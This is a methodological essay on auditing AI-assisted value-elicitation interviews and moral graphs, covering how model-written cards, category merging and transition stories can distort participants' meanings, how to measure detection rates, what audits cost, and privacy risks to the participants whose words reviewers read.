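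The order and wording of questions can vary within one language. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), Anthropic's study of 80,508 interviews, asked people what AI would do "for you" if they could wave a magic wand, which invites a personal hope, and only later asked about concerns. The model placed 9.4% of people's main hopes under "societal transformation", and that share might have been higher if the question had been about their family or their country. Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have kept people focused on the positive. It argues that question order alone wouldn't explain why the link between hoping for a benefit and fearing the matching harm was much stronger for some topics than others. That seems right about the link, but it doesn't show which hopes people would have named if they had been asked about concerns first. Reversing the order for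 a random half of the participants would show that.

Follow-up questions changed many people's answers in that study. Many began with productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would allow them to do, they talked about their lives outside work. For example, a wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. This follow-up resembles asking what good a rule protects, and it probably helped many people clarify what they wanted. An auditor could instead ask a random group "Is there anything else?" and see whether family comes up as often.

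The interviewer's instructions are worth testing too. When Anthropic (2025) introduced the tool with interviews of 1,250 professionals, it included the research goals and its hypotheses about each group in the instructions. Human researchers reviewed the interview plan before it ran. But including the hypotheses may make the interviewer probe harder for the expected answers, so a project should leave them out for a random half of participants. Anthropic published the transcripts, so outsiders could check how often the interviewer mentioned an idea before the participant did.

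### What a category can hide

After the 80,508 interviews, Claude sorted each person's main hope into only one of nine categories. A person's concerns could go into several categories, and people had 2.3 concerns on average.

"Financial independence" was the main hope of 9.7% of people worldwide and 15% in East Asia, the highest share of any region and about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 participants there. The category's description mentions investments, passive income and escaping economic constraints, and one of its quotes is from an entrepreneur in Honduras who pictures relaxing while AI builds the wealth. But the researchers noticed that people in the East Asian quotes often connected the money to family obligations and filial piety, the duty to honor and care for one's parents. One Korean participant needed money for their parents' retirement.

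The label is accurate in that these people do want financial security, but it groups people who want to be free of obligations with people who want to fulfill them, and "independence" describes only the first group. The categories also treat time and money differently. Wanting time with family counts as "time freedom", whose description mentions family, but wanting money for one's parents has no category of its own.

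This example illustrates what a label can hide, but it can't show how much the label hid, because Anthropic gives no count of the East Asians who mentioned their parents and no comparison with Nigerians or Mexicans, who may also want money for their families. The article leaves the details of its method to an appendix and gives no error rate for the sorting in any language. A second analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), warns that Claude's inferences could be wrong where people weren't asked directly, and recommends confirming them with structured surveys. An additional question about what people would do with the money would have helped here.

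There is some evidence that models have particular trouble with what people leave unexplained, as a grandmother might leave the word *respeto*. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared model ratings of interview answers with human ones and examined the 40 cases where they differed most. In 19 of these, the speaker used language specific to their culture or situation without explaining it, such as Marines referring to "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). Another 10 were short replies like "mm-hmm", which the model usually rated lower than people did. The study doesn't report how common unexplained terms were in the cases where the model and humans agreed, so these terms may not have caused the differences.

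Translating the same interviews into several languages and sorting them again would show whether the category depends on the language. For its July 2026 study of Claude's values, Anthropic tested its labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages and still didn't rule out some bias, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This test can't detect a bad category, because a perfect translation of the Korean participant's answer would be sorted into "financial independence" in all eight languages.

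### Testing the merging

To test the categories, an auditor can give community members the same original statements, in their own language, without the model's cards or categories. The members group the statements that express the same concern and name each group. If Korean sorters make one group called "looking after my parents" and another called "not needing a job", but the model put both in a single category, the merged category loses a distinction that matters to them. A second panel from outside the community should sort translations of the statements to show whether the distinction depends on local knowledge.

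Some people make five piles and others make thirty, so the auditor should ask for about as many piles as the software made. The panel's members also won't fully agree with each other, so the auditor shouldn't expect the software to agree with them more than they agree among themselves.

For a moral graph, it is easiest to check pairs of cards. Suppose sorters separate 30 of 100 pairs in which the software merged a Mexican card with an American one, but only 10 of 100 pairs in which it merged two American cards. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so merging probably loses more of what the Mexicans meant. The auditor should also look for cards that the software kept apart but the sorters would join. If one Mexican value is spread over four cards, each card gets fewer votes and ranks lower.

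Counting how often each group's cards disappear takes less work but is easy to misread. When Moral Graph Elicitation merges cards that express the same value, it keeps the first one. If the Americans take part in March and the Mexicans in June, nearly every shared value will have American wording. The auditor can measure the effect of order by rerunning the merging with the cards in random order, which requires no new participants.

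Small groups lose out even in random order. If a cluster contains $a$ cards from one group and $b$ from everyone else, the chance that an outsider wrote the surviving card is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

With 50 Mexicans and 450 Americans spread evenly over the clusters, 90% of Mexican cards would be represented by an American's card, and 10% of American cards by a Mexican's. The difference in group size is enough to produce this gap, so the gap alone isn't evidence of bias. For a fair comparison, the auditor can draw many random groups of 50 Americans and calculate how often someone outside the group wrote the card that represents a member's card. This would also be about 90%.

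A Mexican figure close to 90% isn't reassuring, though. If Mexicans had some values that Americans rarely share, accurate merging would keep those cards separate, and the figure would be lower. A figure as high as the Americans' means either that the two groups care about the same things or that the software fails to distinguish their values. The sorters can help decide which explanation is right.

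### Testing the transition stories

Transition stories determine which of the remaining cards rank higher. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories carry the model's bias and that nobody has measured how much a convincing story can sway participants. The model is instructed to write stories that make moving from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the stories are meant to be somewhat persuasive.

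In the story about discipline and curiosity, the bias could have entered before the model began the narrative. The model first had to state what both values were really about, and it answered achievement and personal growth. Curiosity has a good chance of looking like the better route to those goals. If the model had answered that both values were about becoming someone the family can rely on, discipline would have looked wiser. The context label, "When motivation is an issue", also favors curiosity, while a label such as "When a child disobeys" might not.

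A reversal test shows whether voters are judging the value or the story. The model writes two stories, one in which the narrator moves from discipline to curiosity and one in which the narrator moves the other way. In the second, the narrator might start six hobbies, finish none and let down a younger brother who needed help with his exams, then learn from a grandmother to sit down at the same hour every evening. Each story goes to a random half of the voters, who say whether the narrator became wiser. Here are three invented results.

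| Yes, discipline to curiosity | Yes, curiosity to discipline | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Votes follow the value |
| 80% | 75% | Votes follow the story |
| 40% | 35% | Neither story convinces most people |

Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two shares of yes votes. Because chance decided who read which story, the share of voters who would have approved both is at least

$$y_1 + y_2 - 1$$

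In the second row, that is 55%. In an ordinary vote, voters would have seen only the first story, and 80% would have chosen curiosity.

A participant can reasonably approve both stories, because a rigid person who learns to follow her interests has become wiser, and so has a scattered person who learns to finish things. Participants are judging the character in the story, but the graph records a claim about the values. Some participants will also say yes to almost anything, which has the same effect on the numbers. Whatever the reason, the votes in the second row don't justify a one-way link.

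The American trial had too few votes to test each link this way. With 100 voters for each story, the difference between the two shares has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and testing 100 links would take 20,000 votes. But pooling all the links would have given a good estimate of the average effect. Splitting the trial's 1,500 or so votes evenly between the two directions would give a margin of roughly 5 points, or somewhat more because each person votes three times. An auditor could then run full tests on the links that most affect the ranking.

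The two stories need to be equally good. A model biased toward curiosity may write a vivid story in one direction and a dull one in the other, and voters would appear to prefer the value when they were responding to the writing. People from the participants' community should also write a pair of stories. If curiosity wins with the model's stories but not with theirs, the link depends on the author. Human authors aren't neutral either. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, tested how human and AI conversation partners persuaded 200 people, entirely in Hebrew. They conclude that AI persuasion is robust across settings, so a project shouldn't assume that it is a problem only in English. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest eventually using real changes of mind from participants' chats. This would replace the model's invented plots, but someone would still have to choose which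 changes to show.

Voters can only judge the stories they get. The model selects which values might be wiser versions of others, so it could leave out every story in which someone moves to a particular value. If it writes nine stories in which people move from deference to another value and none in which anyone moves to deference, voters can't link any value to deference as the wiser one, however they vote. The auditor should count the stories leading to and from each card, which takes a few minutes with the project's files.

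## Which checks catch which distortions, and at what cost

Counting transition stories takes a few minutes, but reviewing cards takes weeks, so an auditor has to know which checks are worth the time. The table rates each check against the seven types of distortion on a card and three problems that arise outside the card. "Likely" means the check should catch most cases, "sometimes" means it catches some, and "missed" means it catches few or none. S marks a rating that a study supports, and R marks one based only on reasoning. "Rerunning a step" covers the tests of the interview, the merging and the stories.

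| Distortion | Back-translation | Native-speaker review | Community review | Comparison with original words | Endorsement | Rerunning a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution of a concept | Missed (S) | Sometimes (S) | Likely (R) | Sometimes (S) | Sometimes (S) | Missed (R) |
| Omission | Sometimes (S) | Likely (R) | Likely (R) | Likely (R) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) |
| Addition | Sometimes (S) | Likely (R) | Likely (R) | Likely (R) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) |
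| Loss of specificity | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Likely (R) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) |
| Change of strength or stance | Sometimes (S) | Sometimes (S) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (S) | Missed (S) | Missed (R) |
| Change of frame | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (S) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) |
| Exclusion by format | Missed (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) | Sometimes (R) |
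| Answers that the chatbot suggested | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Likely (R) |
| Merging of different values | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Sometimes (R) | Likely (R) |
| Slanted transition stories | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Likely (R) |

Studies support only 11 of the 60 ratings, and those studies were about questionnaires, manuals, essays and political opinions rather than values cards. The back-translation ratings apply only to translation errors. If the model changes the meaning while writing an English card from English text, every rating in that column becomes "missed".

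Back-translation misses substitutions like the grandmother's *respeto*. In Behr's study, native speakers found such problems by reading the translation itself. In Epstein's study, bilingual raters preferred the versions an expert committee produced.

Endorsement is weakest where a card is more emphatic or more agreeable than what the participant said. The British writers in Röttger and colleagues' study kept AI paragraphs that made them sound more extreme. Endorsement is rated "sometimes" for substitution because participants in Hall's choice-blindness study noticed about half of the statements that reversed their answers. That rating may be too high for a card as agreeable as "healthy communication".

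Community review gets the best rating for catching substitutions, but that rating is based only on reasoning. Nobody seems to have given community reviewers altered values cards and counted how many they found. A project that spends most of its audit money on community review should therefore measure how well it catches substitutions.

Most checks on single cards can't catch the distortions in the last three rows, or a lean that exists only across many cards. Suppose 100 participants each say something that could fairly become a card about duty or a card about choice, and the pipeline writes the choice card 95 times. A reviewer who read the cards one at a time would be right to pass all 100. Only a comparison across the group would reveal the lean. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* made this kind of comparison and found that model edits pushed essays in a common direction.

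### Measuring how much a check finds

An auditor can measure any check's detection rate by planting distortions, as in the endorsement test, and its false alarm rate by counting how often it flags cards known to be faithful.

A check's measured detection rate depends on which distortions the auditor plants. Suppose a check catches 90% of additions and 20% of substitutions. If half the planted distortions are of each type, its detection rate is 55%. If 80% of the real distortions are substitutions and the rest are additions, it catches only 34% of the real distortions. The auditor should therefore report a rate for each type. Modeling the planted distortions on ones that reviewers have confirmed makes them more realistic, but still leaves out patterns that nobody has noticed.

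Combining two checks helps most when they miss different things. If one catches 40% of distortions and the other 50%, and they work independently, together they miss 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. In general, if $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares that each check misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. With that correlation, the two checks would miss 35% instead of 30%. If the better check caught everything the weaker one did, they would miss 50%, and the weaker check would add nothing.

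Using a judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that errors overlap more when two models come from the same company, but also when both are accurate, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. A person who hasn't seen the model's verdict is therefore probably a better second check than another model.

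The overlap should be worst when the model that writes the cards also judges them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected errors in their own output 64.5% less often, on average, than the same errors in outside text. For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gap was 41.4%. Making the models produce a word that signals a correction reduced the gap by 89%, which suggests that they often had the knowledge to fix the error. An auditor who has to use the same model should at least start a new session and present the card as somebody else's. But if the model has learned that *respeto* means mutual respect, it will repeat that error in every session.

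### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Planted distortions show how often a check finds errors the auditor invented. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates how many real distortions remain. Biologists trap and mark some animals, release them and trap again. If many animals in the second catch are marked, the population is probably small.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain how software engineers apply this to errors in code. For values cards, suppose Ana finds 20 distortions, Beatriz finds 15 in the same set of cards, and 10 are on both lists. Beatriz found 10 of Ana's 20, or half. If she finds half of all distortions, her 15 imply a total of 30. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the two counts and $m$ for the overlap, the estimate is

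$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The two women found 25 different distortions between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain unfound. A correction for small samples, due to the statistician Chapman, lowers the total slightly:

$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{21 \times 16}{11} - 1 \approx 29.5$$

*Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends reporting a range as well. Here a rough 95% interval for the total runs up to 36, so from 0 to 11 distortions could remain. That range holds only if four assumptions are true.

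| Assumption | How it could fail | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers work independently | Ana and Beatriz discuss the cards, or have similar backgrounds | Usually too low |
| All distortions are equally easy to find | A missing "not" is easier to see than a change from duty to choice | Too low |
| Every flag marks a real distortion | Ana also flags faithful cards | Too high |
| The auditor can tell when two flags match | Ana writes "too soft" and Beatriz writes "the duty is gone" | Too high if the auditor treats them as different |

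Unequal difficulty is the most serious of these for an audit. Suppose there are 60 distortions, 30 obvious and 30 subtle, and each reviewer independently finds 60% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. On average, each would find 19.5, with about 10.9 in common, giving an estimated total of 35. The auditor would think about 7 remained when the true number was about 32.

False alarms can be just as misleading. If Ana and Beatriz had each wrongly flagged five different cards, their counts of correct flags would be 15 and 10, still with 10 in common. The estimate would fall from 30 to 15, all of which they had already found.

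Software engineers disagree about using capture-recapture with only two people. El-Emam and Laitenberger ran simulations and concluded that using Chapman's estimator to decide whether to reinspect a document led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* used data from actual inspections and found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. An auditor with two readers can still take a high estimate as a reason to look again, but can't rely on a low one when deciding whether to stop.

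### When a sample shows no distortion

Suppose a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen cards and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of all cards were distorted, the chance of drawing 60 faithful ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so a true rate of about 5% is roughly the highest consistent with the sample. The rule of three approximates this calculation. After $n$ cases with no events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

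Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked before drawing any conclusion from a zero. For an audit, the detection rate $d$ answers that question, and the limit becomes approximately

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If a reviewer who catches half of all distortions finds none in 60 cards, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The formula treats the detection rate $d$ as known, so uncertainty about $d$ raises this limit further. It also assumes a random sample, so 60 cards from the people who happened to reply first would be weak evidence about everyone else.

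The limit applies separately to each language. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers can apply the rule within subgroups such as age or sex. If the 60 cards include 20 in each of three languages, the limit is 5% for the whole set but about 14% for each language, even with a perfect reviewer. The combined result could look good because of Spanish and Hindi even if the Tagalog result is bad. A 5% limit in every language requires 60 cards per language, and a 1% limit requires 300.

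### A budget for 500 participants in three languages

Suppose a nonprofit wants to interview 500 people, about 167 each in Spanish, Hindi and Tagalog, using a pipeline that works in English. The amounts below are in US dollars and exclude software development, taxes and the participants' travel or internet costs.

The interviews themselves would be inexpensive. Klingefjord and colleagues report that each participant's interview took 15 minutes and about 35,000 tokens, the pieces of words by which developers charge for model use. They recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying at least $12 an hour and adds a fee of 33.3% for nonprofits or 42.9% for companies. Paying 500 people the minimum rate for 15 minutes each would cost $2,000, including the nonprofit fee.

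Model use adds little to the cost. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens the model reads and $20 per million it writes. Anthropic says its newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. Klingefjord and colleagues used GPT-4, which splits text differently from either, but adding 30% gives a rough allowance of 45,500 tokens per person. If the model reads four-fifths of these and writes the rest, Opus would cost $164 in total. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $328 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about $4. Hindi and Tagalog often need more tokens than English, but even three times as many would cost under $500 with Opus.

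Most of the audit's cost is people's time, and hourly rates are uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives a median of $28.93 an hour for US employees in May 2025. The top tenth earned more than $103,660 a year, or about $50 an hour for full-time work. These figures exclude the self-employed, whom a short project would mostly hire. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *Editorial Rates*, used here as a substitute for rates for freelance language work, reports that freelancers typically charged $45 to $60 an hour for copyediting nonfiction in 2025, and $65 to $75 for project management. The budget assumes $50 an hour for bilingual readers, translators and interviewers, and $70 for a coordinator.

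For community reviewers, it assumes $30 an hour, between the $75 that STELA paid and the roughly $3 that participants in the Indian focus groups received. Rates in job advertisements vary too much to suggest a single figure. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* (December 2026), the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of AI training work.

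All the quantities in the table, including the reading time, are planning assumptions. An interview and its card might run to 750 words, or three standard pages. Freelance nonfiction copyeditors edit five to nine pages an hour, so at the faster pace each reviewer needs 20 minutes per card. Participants cost $16 an hour, including the nonprofit fee.

| Item | Calculation | Small budget | Large budget |
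|---|---|---|---|
| Free written answer before the chat | 250 people × 5 minutes | $333 | $333 |
| Asking what the card leaves out or adds | 500 people × 3 minutes | $400 | $400 |
| Model judge | 500 cards × 10 runs | $65 | $65 |
| Writing planted distortions | 60 cards × 10 minutes at $50 an hour | $500 | $500 |
| One bilingual reader per language | 240 or 560 cards × 20 minutes at $50 an hour | $4,000 | $9,333 |
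| Another bilingual reader per language | 240 cards × 20 minutes at $50 an hour | $0 | $4,000 |
| Translating cards for community reviewers | 240 cards × 15 minutes at $50 an hour | $0 | $3,000 |
| Community review | 240 cards × 4 reviewers × 20 minutes, plus a 4-hour discussion per language, at $30 an hour | $0 | $11,040 |
| Cards written by people | 90 interviews × 2 writers × 45 minutes at $50 an hour | $0 | $6,750 |
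| Human interviewers | 90 interviews × 30 minutes at $50 an hour | $0 | $2,250 |
| Community members sorting statements | 18 people × 3 hours at $30 an hour | $0 | $1,620 |
| Reversed transition stories | 10 links × 200 votes × 2 minutes | $0 | $1,067 |
| Asking participants again after a week | 500 people × 10 minutes | $0 | $1,333 |
| Coordination | 40 or 160 hours at $70 an hour | $2,800 | $11,200 |
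| **Total** | | **$8,098** | **$52,891** |

The 240 cards consist of 60 real and 20 altered cards in each language. In the large budget, one reader per language reads every card, real and altered. The judge compares each statement and card five times in each order. Each comparison uses 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at the half price Anthropic charges for requests that don't need an immediate response.

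Even the small audit costs almost four times as much as the interviews. The large one would cost more than the $50,000 that the Meaning Alignment Institute estimated for participants and computation in its planned worldwide run. The audits cost more because a model can interview someone for about 33 cents at Opus prices, but a person still needs 20 minutes to check its work.

The large total is sensitive to the assumed rates. Paying bilingual staff the median employee wage would reduce it to about $42,000. Paying community reviewers and sorters at STELA's rate instead would raise it to about $72,000. Finding older people who don't use online platforms would cost more in either case, because someone would have to recruit them locally.

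### What the larger budget buys

An audit on the small budget can reveal a serious problem but can't measure it precisely. With 20 altered cards per language, a detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The audit also can't establish a moderate difference between groups. If a reader confirmed distortions in 10% of 60 Spanish cards and 20% of 60 Hindi cards, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

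Reading all 167 cards per language would reduce that margin to about 8 points and cost an extra $5,333. This is worth doing if the audit is meant to compare groups. The comparison assumes that the readers are equally strict and equally good at finding distortions, which the planted cards can only roughly confirm. The rest of the large budget mostly pays for different kinds of evidence, especially from people who know the participants' way of life.

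### Delay, fatigue and false alarms

Each community reviewer would spend about 27 hours reading and 4 hours in discussion. At ten hours a week, that takes about three weeks, plus the time to find the reviewers and translate the cards. If the project moves to a newer model in the meantime, the results will apply to a pipeline it no longer uses. The auditor can save the planted cards and the reviewed sample and rerun at least part of the audit on the new model.

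The questions in the small budget add three minutes to a 15-minute session, and the free written answer adds five more for half the participants. The large budget adds another ten minutes a week later. Tired participants are more likely to approve whatever is on the screen, so adding questions could weaken the endorsement check. Giving different checks to randomly chosen groups would be better than giving everyone all of them.

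False alarms take up time too. If 5% of the translations contained an error, and machine back-translation did as well as it did before training in Oksanen's study, 500 cards would raise about 136 flags, of which 22 would be real errors. Checking all the flags at 20 minutes each would cost about $2,300, or more than $100 per real error. A stronger model would probably do better, but the project would have to measure that.

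False alarms add up across checks, as they do across reviewers. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of faithful cards, together they flag 41%, so a second person should look at a flagged card before anyone changes it.

### The privacy risk of showing people's words to reviewers

Almost every useful check needs the participant's original statement, which is also the part most likely to identify her, even after her name is removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used widely available AI models with web search on 24 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published, and linked 6 of them to specific published work. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended this to all 1,250 interviews in the collection and found 43 matches that held up to repeated checking.

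Outsiders can use those same transcripts to check whether an idea came from the participant or the chatbot, but publishing them exposed some participants. Wen and Li also tested defenses on artificial interviews built from public information about real people. Of the interviews that models could match to the right person before masking, about 85% remained identifiable after names and similar details were masked. A project that wants outside scrutiny should therefore invite a few auditors to read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement instead of posting them online.

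A grandmother who has never published anything is harder to find through a web search, but a neighbor could still recognize her from her statement. Suppose all the Spanish-speaking participants come from a town of 20,000, and a reviewer knows 500 people there. If the participants and the reviewer's acquaintances are both random samples of the town, each statement has a 2.5% chance of coming from someone she knows. If she reads 80 statements, there is an 87% chance that at least one comes from an acquaintance. In a city of 9 million, the chance would be about 0.4%. She might not recognize the acquaintance, but an account of a grandson who won't do his homework gives her a good chance of doing so.

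A reviewer who recognizes the person behind a statement can do harm even without telling anyone. The grandmother may have described a family quarrel, and the reviewer may know the other people involved. The auditor can reduce the risk by removing details that don't affect the meaning, but the details that make community knowledge useful are often the ones that identify a person. Reviewers should be free to hand back a statement as soon as they suspect they know who made it, without having to say whom they suspect. For abortion, loss of faith and similar subjects, it may be right to use a reader from outside the community, even though that reader will be less informed.

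Model judges create a separate copy of the data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that using its Fable models requires keeping data for 30 days by default, with exceptions for some customers. A project that has promised participants that no outsider will hold their words needs different terms or a model it runs on its own computers.

### In what order to add checks

Some precautions take almost no effort but are hard to add later, so every project should include them from the start. The software should keep the original statements in their original language, record who introduced each phrase, merge the cards in random order, and show half of the voters each transition story in reverse. Participants should decide before the interview who may read their words.

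With a small budget, the next checks to add are bilingual readers and planted distortions. Readers who compare the interview with the card can catch most kinds of distortion on a single card, and the planted distortions show how reliable those readers are. The free-form written answer and the questions about what is missing cost another $733 in total. Machine back-translation is worth adding only if the model is weak in one of the languages.

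If the project will publish a moral graph, it should spend the next $2,700 on sorting statements and on using reversed stories to fully test the most important links. Both checks are inexpensive, and no other check in the table is likely to catch bad merging or slanted stories. A project that will publish only separate cards can skip them.

Community review is the next priority, at about $14,000 including translation. It costs more than another bilingual reader, but a reader with the same education as the others may miss the same distortions, and the table gives community review its best ratings for substitutions and lost specificity. If there is less money, reviewing one language thoroughly would be better than reviewing three superficially. That language should be the one whose speakers live least like the people who wrote most of the model's training data.

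Once the audit has found a shift in one group, cards written by people become worthwhile because they help show whether the model caused it. If the shift was already in the transcripts, using human interviewers helps answer the same question. Adding another bilingual reader per language and going back to the participants can come last, when the project needs a better estimate of the distortion that remains.

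The auditor should stop measuring once the next step is obvious. Suppose the reader in the small budget confirms that 20 of 60 Spanish cards turned duties into choices. The true rate is then probably between 21% and 45%, and the project needs to change how it writes cards even if the rate is only 21%. The money for community review would then be better spent on the corrected cards.
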